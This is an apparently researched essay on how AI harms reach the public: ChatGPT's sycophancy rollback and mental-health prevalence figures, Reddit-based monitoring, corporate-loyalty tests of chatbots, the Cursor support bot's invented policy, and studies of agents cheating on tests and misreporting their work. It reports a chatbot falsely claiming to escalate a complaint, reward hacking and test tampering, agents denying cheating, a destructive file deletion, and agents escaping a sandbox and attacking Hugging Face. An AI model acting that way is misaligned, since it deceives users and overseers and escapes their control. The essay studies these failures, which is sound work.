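The fault was easy to publicize on social media because it seemed to affect everybody and anyone could reproduce it. Dai and colleagues point out that social media mainly reveals faults that people want to share. A fault that affects a small group, or that develops over weeks of conversation, rarely fits into a popular post.

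How far the posts influenced OpenAI is less certain. Dai and colleagues regard them as essential to the rollback. OpenAI thanked everyone who had "spoken up", but in its accounts it credited "internal signals, including user feedback" and did not mention X or Reddit. The company had its own data on the same days, so the posts may have prompted the decision or merely confirmed it. The posts did let people outside OpenAI recognise the problem before the company explained it.

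### Delusions, dependence and suicidal crises

Other harms had been building for longer. In March 2025, OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to a New York Times investigation excerpted on the MIT Media Lab's website as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. That month, researchers published a study of heavy users that OpenAI had carried out with the lab. The study gave safety researchers the idea of reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months.

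OpenAI could have counted such conversations but was not yet doing so. A reprint of the same investigation, Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI was therefore not hiding a number it knew, though the public was as uninformed as if it had been.

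Outsiders had to rely on individual cases:

- **Press.** The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.
- **Complaints to regulators.** Wired reported in October 2025 that the US Federal Trade Commission had received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT. Most concerned ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but a handful described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. Some people said they had written to the Commission because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI.
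- **Support groups.** The Human Line Project, which began in Canada in 2025, brought together people who had experienced such crises and their relatives.
- **Lawsuits.** By February 2026 a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding in California, and lawyers planned to file more, as OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) acknowledged.

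In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records that none of the other routes would reveal.

These routes miss most of the people affected. People with delusions may not recognise them, and those who die cannot report what happened. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Before her death, the only record of those thoughts was in a private conversation.

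In at least one case, ChatGPT also gave false information about reporting. Allan Brooks, a Canadian father, became convinced during long conversations with it that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, describes what Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found when he read the exchange. When Brooks realised something was wrong, ChatGPT told him it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI, and later that it had done so, although it had no means of doing this. The transcript does not show that the model aimed to deceive him, since it may have just produced the reply that best fitted the conversation. But Brooks had reason to believe that he had reported a failure when OpenAI had received nothing.

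### What OpenAI published in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how common these conversations were. Platformer converted the estimates from percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
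|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and cannot be added together. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs.

These figures count people who may be in distress, whatever the cause, so they are closer to a measure of exposure than to a count of harms. Many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Even so, the figures show how little outsiders could see. The New York Times had found fewer than one case for every 10,000 people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis or mania.

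OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each sign, had outside clinicians review them, and used automated systems to detect matching conversations. Its post warns that small differences in method can change the results greatly because the signs are so rare. Two properties of a detector matter here. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. They are related to the true share by

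true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

If the 0.15% were a raw share of flagged users, a precision of 50% and a recall of 80% would put the true share at about 0.09%, or 750,000 people. With a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, it would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million. OpenAI may already have corrected for classification errors, but it published neither precision nor recall, so nobody outside the company can tell.

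A weekly percentage also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting the accounts its systems flagged at least once in a year.

OpenAI said much less about how often ChatGPT responded badly. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default, had reduced inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. It did not give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on these subjects, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they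 were likely to cause failures, and said that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic".

Clinicians also compared responses from different models and judged the new model's responses better. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, so even a perfect audit would leave some uncertainty about what counts as a failure. The post names no outside body that checked the prevalence figures.

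### Later disclosures and outside tests

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but it gave no new percentages. If the share with signs of suicidal intent had stayed at 0.15%, the number of these users would have risen to more than 1.35 million, but the share could have risen or fallen. OpenAI has also described internally tested work on risks that become clear only over several conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

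In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Around the same time, critics faulted the chatbot's safeguards for failing to alert parents of teenagers at risk of suicide, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) in the Los Angeles Times. The child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

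Anyone with an account can run tests like these without OpenAI's help. The tests can prove that a safeguard sometimes fails, but they cannot measure how often it fails in ordinary use. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists facts the group could not establish from outside, including how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to reach parents, and how often the system failed to send one.

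### What Reddit posts could have revealed earlier

Public posts can partly make up for the missing data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written by 89,346 people between December 2022 and November 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and a language model labelled them. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

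Both trends turned upwards when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But the researchers' method could place a turning point only at one of twelve major releases, so the match is less striking than it looks. They do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the increase.

They then simulated a monitor that used only the posts available at each date. It raised an alert when the share of posts about a chosen topic was significantly more than 5% above its earlier average, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. For posts about therapy, the earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

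This is good evidence that outsiders could have spotted the growth in emotional use, but the researchers chose to watch therapy in the simulation because they already knew it had become important. Watching many topics at once would typically have delayed the alert by only a few weeks. The choice of topic model mattered more, and the one built from the forum's first 16 weeks never raised an alert about therapy.

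An alert would not have shown that anyone was being harmed either. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone also described a positive effect on the writer's life. OpenAI had written about emotional reliance when it documented GPT-4o in August 2024, and the Washington Post ran an article on therapy with chatbots four days before the simulated alert, so the general concern was already public. The monitor would have added outside evidence that this use was growing, which could have justified asking OpenAI for its own numbers.

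Posts can also show how strongly people feel about a rare use. OpenAI's economists reported that only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum (30%) involved emotional use. Forum users are not typical, so this does not show that the 1.9% figure is wrong.

OpenAI does not run Reddit, but the researchers used its models to process and label the posts. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, and another team could repeat the analysis with different software because the posts are public.

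### An estimate built on OpenAI's percentages

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate the harm itself. They considered conversations in which people in the United States seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often a chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The calculation has three steps:

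1. They estimated how many Americans used any major chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's published user totals, the share of its users in the US and its share of chatbot web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by OpenAI's 0.15% and added up the months, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
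3. They multiplied these by the share of bad responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

This produced about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so the average failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that chatbots probably became safer per conversation even as the total harm grew.

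The table below shows what happens to the estimate under other assumptions, which are illustrative.

| Assumption | Harmful in 2024 | Harmful in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| 0.3% of users at risk in both years | 4.8 million | 8 million | 1.7 times |
| 0.075% at risk in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025 | 1.2 million | 4 million | 3.3 times |
| Failure rates a tenth as high | 240,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 times |

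As with reporting bias, only a change in the percentage affects the growth. The Reddit analysis gives some reason to expect a change, because emotional use seems to have increased over the period. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure only once, in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues had to apply it to two full years and to every company's chatbot. By May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini.

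The failure rates are the weakest part because they come from conversations that OpenAI selected for difficulty. The true rates were probably much lower, so the estimate of millions of harmful conversations could be far too high. The conclusion that chatbots became safer also depends entirely on these rates. Mengesha and colleagues express medium confidence in that conclusion, and their model gives it a probability of only 59%.

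Incident databases are not an independent check. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, the researchers' software found two matching harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Studying conversations without reading them

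Providers can look for patterns without having staff read every conversation. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that does this. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, is instructed to summarise each conversation without personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups drawn from too few people. Claude describes each remaining group and checks the description for private information. Analysts normally see only these descriptions.

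Clio can find problems that nobody thought to look for. But Dai and colleagues observe that it processes all kinds of chats, while aggregated individual reporting collects those that people consider harmful. Clio's privacy protections can also hide rare failures. If 100 conversations in a sample shared a dangerous fault and the system showed only groups of at least 200, analysts would never see the fault.

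Anthropic's researchers have since used similar methods to look for specific harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 of them. Users tended to rate conversations with such risks more favourably than others, which supports OpenAI's explanation of why its ratings did not reveal the sycophancy. But these figures, like OpenAI's, come from the company that makes the chatbot.

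There are good reasons to keep the conversations themselves private. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and removing names may not hide the identity of someone who has described their job, family and illness. If users expected strangers to read their messages, some might stop asking for help.

The argument for outside access is that the provider decides what to count and whether to publish it, even though the results can be used against it in court. OpenAI was facing the states' investigation while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Privacy cannot justify withholding everything, because a detector's precision and recall, the sample size and the number of accounts flagged in a year would reveal nothing about any individual.

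Outside auditors would have to read some private messages, and how many depends on what they want to check. They could measure the detector's precision to within about five percentage points by reading a random sample of 400 flagged conversations. Measuring recall is much harder because they would also have to find cases the detector missed. Estimating a share of 0.15% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 real cases. To include that many, a simple random sample would need to cover a week of conversations from about 64,000 users, nearly all of whom would have shown no sign of suicidal intent.

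Auditors could reduce the intrusion by writing artificial conversations and running them through OpenAI's detector, although these might be easier to classify than real ones. Auditors could also work inside the company's systems and take away only totals. Both approaches require OpenAI to cooperate, either voluntarily or under a legal duty, and it is not settled how much access to chatbot data EU law gives researchers.

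Some researchers avoid the problem by asking users to donate their transcripts. Dai and colleagues cite two such studies. One, from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also found that emotional use was growing, and the other examined delusional conversations in detail. Donors have agreed to share what they wrote, and the provider cannot choose which conversations the researchers see. However, donors are not a random sample, and a person who still believes in a delusion has little reason to offer the conversation as evidence of a fault.

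## Experiments on what AI systems rank, answer and report about themselves

ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had passed on his complaint, but his transcript alone cannot show how often this happens. Experiments can help because researchers can give a model the same kind of request thousands of times, or change one group's feed and leave another's alone. Some experiments test the feeds, search pages and chatbots through which the public hears about failures. Others test what AI agents (models that carry out tasks largely by themselves) report to the people in charge of them.

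### Re-ranking a feed from the browser

Outsiders have measured how a change in ranking affects X's users, though nobody outside X has measured how its feed ranked complaints about Grok. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of reranking without X's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. The server moved hostile posts down the feed for one group of participants and added extra ones for another.

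The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Everybody saw their normal feed for the first three days, and control groups kept it for the other seven. In total 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study, according to its preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which gives these results:

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
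|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100), with 95% confidence interval | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The changes in warmth were small, and their confidence intervals almost included zero. According to the preprint, they were about as large as three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The effect on anger had faded by the final survey. Neither change in ranking significantly affected how often people liked or shared posts.

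The extension had an effect by reordering posts alone. "We didn't remove anything," said Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, in a Northeastern University article. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. These two findings matter most for reporting channels. If a feed demoted complaints about a product as strongly as the extension demoted hostile posts, users would see about a tenth as many of them. In the earlier calculation, a cut of that size reduced an observer's chance of noticing a pattern from 88% to about 1%.

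Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about political parties, not whether people discovered a fault. Researchers could test this by using a similar extension to demote complaints about one product, then asking participants how common they thought the problem was. The extension could only reorder posts that X had sent to a participant or add posts from other participants' feeds, so it could not reveal a post that X had withheld from all of them. Operators can also act against such tools, as Facebook did when it disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the Ad Observatory.

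### AI summaries in search

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported experiments in which biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Participants chose from a list of links, whereas Google now often puts an AI-written summary above the list.

The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions, which people may be able to answer without opening a page. Google has since added a chatbot-style search mode, so the figures may no longer describe typical use.

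Fewer clicks could make a shared failure harder to discover. Someone who searches for an unexplained logout might read a one-paragraph summary and never open the forum thread where forty other people describe the same problem. But a good summary might mention that many users are affected, so the searcher would not need to find the thread. Click figures cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to compare summaries of known faults with the underlying pages.

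### Chatbots on their makers' failings

A person who suspects a shared fault may also ask a chatbot, perhaps one made by the company responsible. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models are more lenient toward their own makers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and gave them to 21 models from the same companies, with 25 kinds of question, such as whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable its language, content and completeness were to the company. The scoring models were not told which model had written the answer.

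Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are more generous to everybody, so a direct comparison of scores would mislead. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how much more favourable a model was to its maker than these two factors would predict. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1, that a company's models average 0.55 on stories about the company and 0.45 on other stories. Models from other companies average 0.40 and 0.45 on the same two sets. The stories about the company are evidently more damaging, so the partiality is

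(0.55 − 0.45) − (0.40 − 0.45) = 0.15,

not the 0.10 that the company's own models would suggest. The actual estimates were:

| Company | Partiality towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
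| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's figure is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. No user could detect a bias of that size from one conversation. Finke and Casper had registered their method in advance, and the results for the first four companies are much too strong to be chance.

One of Finke and Casper's examples concerned a failed reporting channel. The story described a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted that the delay was a legitimate complaint but advised the user to keep the subscription. Finke and Casper chose unusually favourable examples, so most answers were less one-sided.

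At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may have reduced the bias, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models raised the possibility that the user was testing them, for instance with fabricated documents. All of these answers concerned news from after the models' training data ended, and none suggested that the question was part of a systematic evaluation. But when Finke and Casper controlled for the training dates, the results hardly changed.

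The models already had the article, so the results show how they discussed a known problem, not whether they would have mentioned it unprompted. This limitation is more important for people trying to discover a failure. The overall score also combines tone with completeness, so a company could score high because its models left out damaging facts or because they described all of them more gently.

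The causes remain unknown. Finke and Casper suggest three, which broadly match the three forms of channel control:

- The company may have trained or instructed the model to protect its reputation. People can certainly steer a model in this way, as someone at xAI did with Grok's instructions in February 2025. Finke and Casper also point to Anthropic's published guidance, which asks Claude to be cautious about causing reputational harm to the company. That passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, but a model might apply it more widely.
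- The bias may be a side effect of training, for example if the data included employees' favourable writing about their employer.
- The model may have developed a tendency to protect its maker without anybody training it to.

Other tests of favouritism give mixed results. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own companies and chief executives in word-association tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) varied the company tagged in a post and asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Two GPT models gave the same estimate when the company was OpenAI, and Gemini's estimate moved against Google. Neither test concerned a company's failings, so Finke and Casper's experiment is the main direct evidence, and even there models from three of the seven companies showed no bias.

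### The Cursor support bot

In April 2025, the support channel for Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, gave users a false explanation for a fault. Cursor had begun logging people out when they switched devices. The Fortune journalist Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users who contacted support received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and according to eWeek, the real cause was a security update.

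Sam's reply cited an invented policy, which gave users a reason to stop looking for a fault they could still have suspected if their complaints had gone unanswered. The New York Times reported that several customers received the message, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. If two of them had compared emails, the matching replies would have made the policy look more credible.

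A user instead described the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Other users complained and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then replied on Reddit that the bot was wrong and that people could use Cursor on several machines. The company apologised, gave refunds and began labelling AI-written support replies. There is no evidence that anyone told the bot to lie or that it was trying to hide the fault. Language models often invent plausible explanations when they lack the facts.

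eWeek and NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* both say the Reddit post that started the discussion was later deleted, but neither establishes who deleted it or why. The author, a forum moderator or the company could each have had a reason. The deletion did little to hide the failure, because the user had also posted on Hacker News and journalists still quoted the main messages afterward.

A 2026 complaint on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Mod-bot overbearing*, describes a more systematic loss of reports. The user had repeatedly tried to report login problems, and each time a moderation bot told them to email support instead. The bot's message says that the forum team has no access to the login systems and that "we've unlisted this thread to keep the forum organized". The bot gives the same advice to people who have already emailed support and received no answer.

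The rule has a sensible purpose, since login problems can involve private account details. But if the bot applies it as the message suggests, it hides the threads where people could see that others have the same login fault. This is one user's report, and it doesn't show how many threads the bot has unlisted.

### Good indicators without good results

A company that relies on an AI agent's own account of its work faces a similar problem. Measurement tampering means making the indicators look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. If a supervisor asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, the agent can repair the fault or alter the tests. Either way, the supervisor sees every test pass. Meta's staff did something like altering the tests when they deleted the scam ads that regulators were likely to search for.

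In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues published a benchmark for detecting tampering with measurements. It contained cases where every measurement was positive, either because the desired outcome had occurred or because something had interfered with the measurements. Their detection methods beat simple alternatives on most of the data but were far from perfect.

More recent experiments examine what agents do when they have an opportunity to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited the record of every attempt. Models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system. The share that they solved honestly was therefore

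41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%.

The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Models also searched the web less and probed the testing system more, so a supervisor who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

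Auditing transcripts is slow, and both people and AI judges make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants known loopholes in ordinary computing tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent has used one. This makes the count of exploited loopholes more reliable, although it covers only the planted ones.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results. They include:

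| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. This kind of cheating could harm people who don't know an agent was involved.

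Small differences may not be informative, though large ones are. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's result. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It funds its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker's headline rate counts cheating but doesn't measure whether the agent later lied about it.

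Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* comes from a project that has published 3,607 incidents users described in public posts. The project's classifier labelled 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the incidents, and the project cannot calculate a rate because there is no count of how many tasks agents completed. The numbers also leave out the most successful tampering, because users can report only what they discover.

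Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that learned that passing the visible tests was enough but saw no other agent's work, 33% cheated. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

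The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new task with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A supervisor should therefore be careful about treating matching reports from several agents as independent confirmation, because the agents may all have copied the same shortcut.

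### Asking an agent what it did

Models sometimes misdescribe their own work, so the simplest check for cheating, asking the agent, can fail. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code it had no way to run. When testers questioned these claims, the model made up more details to defend them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined more recent models in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find a hidden code without breaking the rules. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, but all five models tried to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked about these attempts afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as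 wrong less than half the time.

Admitting an action but calling it permitted is a different failure from denying the action. The admission still gives the supervisor useful information, and AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules. Denying the action is a false report, whatever the reason. AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. In other cases, a model considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway.

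A denial still has some value as evidence. Suppose an agent cheats in 200 of 1,000 jobs, admits it half the time, and never confesses to cheating it has not done. It will deny cheating in 900 jobs, and 100 of those denials, or 11%, will be false. A denial should therefore lower the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the agent cheated in a given job from 20% to 11%.

AISI looked for cheating through manual review and an automated monitor that read each model's actions and reasoning. It tested the monitor against known examples, but the monitor can miss cheating, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to break into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service. This set off a security alert, so AISI did not have to depend on the model to disclose the attempt.

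A company outside OpenAI also revealed a more serious failure in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

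### Training models to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI tried to make models' own reports more reliable by training a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it had to follow and states whether it followed them. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report's contents don't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep any reward the cheating earned and receive more for admitting it.

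This removes one incentive to conceal cheating, because the model isn't penalised for confessing. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of cases, it would have hidden about 22% of its violations, compared with about 9% if it did so in 50% of cases.

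Confessions do not prevent the misbehaviour. A model that has misunderstood an instruction may also report sincerely, but wrongly, that it complied. During training, OpenAI needs some way to judge which confessions are honest, and errors by the judge could train the model to confess dishonestly. The method is most useful when somebody independent can check a sample of the confessions against records of what the model did.

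Confessions to the operator also do not inform the public unless the operator publishes them.

### Models and complaints about themselves

No known experiment has shown a model secretly filtering the public's complaints about itself. The closest finding comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), in which the model sometimes used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate results. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, and AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. The model was pursuing a cybersecurity task, not trying to protect its reputation with users, but the finding shows that a model can interfere with what other people report when this helps it complete a task.

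Researchers could test complaint filtering more directly by giving a model a large set of user complaints to summarise, half naming the model and half naming a rival. If the complaints were otherwise identical, any consistent difference in what the model left out would be evidence of bias. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, already includes prompts for testing whether a model distorts the stance of a text when summarising it, but they use political and social opinions, not complaints about the model.

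If a model omitted 10% of complaints about its rival and 13% of complaints about itself, such a test would need about 1,800 complaints of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Outsiders could run the test through a model's public interface, but an operator may use a different version or different instructions to sort its real complaints. To check that system, outsiders would need both the original complaints and the summaries that reached the staff.

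## Statistical tests that find a shared failure in individual reports

Experiments can show how a model treats complaints, but not which failures people meet in ordinary use. Finding those failures requires collecting people's reports and looking for patterns in them, which is the purpose of aggregated individual reporting. Dai and colleagues' definition also requires the scheme's administrator, who may be the operator, a client organisation or a third party, to act on certain results. An operator might withdraw a faulty update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while a hospital might change its rules on when staff may use a tool.

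Many schemes collect reports without analysing them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from studying them together. Databases built from news stories don't qualify either, because they cover events involving many different systems. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for an AI system that was in mainstream use and met their definition.

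Outsiders have run narrower versions. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its software as a result.

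### The US vaccine reporting system

The best working model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run jointly by two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, and doctors and manufacturers must report certain kinds. Because the agencies run VAERS, it is an out-of-band channel for complaints about a vaccine maker.

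Staff who monitor vaccine reports look for "signals", which are unusual patterns or unusually high numbers of reports, and then investigate them with other data. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* states that a report does not establish that a vaccine caused the problem. When scientists investigate, they find that most reported events are unrelated to the vaccine.

A small number of reports can still be enough to prompt an investigation. Jake Scott, a doctor, writes in CIDRAP's opinion article *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that in July 1999 the CDC published 15 reports of infants who had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after receiving the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. The CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer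 withdrew the vaccine.

A larger number of reports can be less conclusive. According to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, VAERS received 160 reports of intussusception after a newer rotavirus vaccine between February 2006 and September 2007. The reports showed no increased risk over the three weeks after vaccination compared with the normal rate in infants, but the cases clustered in the first week. Investigators turned to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which doesn't depend on anyone filing a report because it receives weekly records of vaccinations and hospital visits from several healthcare organisations. Two early studies with these records found no increased risk, though larger studies later found a small one.

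VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, usually can't be used to calculate how often those problems occur, because nobody knows how many people received each vaccine. A lot of 100,000 doses will normally attract more reports than a lot of 3,000, even if both are equally safe. *What is VAERS and what does it do*, a guide from the US health department, describes a group that overlooked this and labelled the lots with the most reports as toxic.

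### Comparing a group's reports with its size

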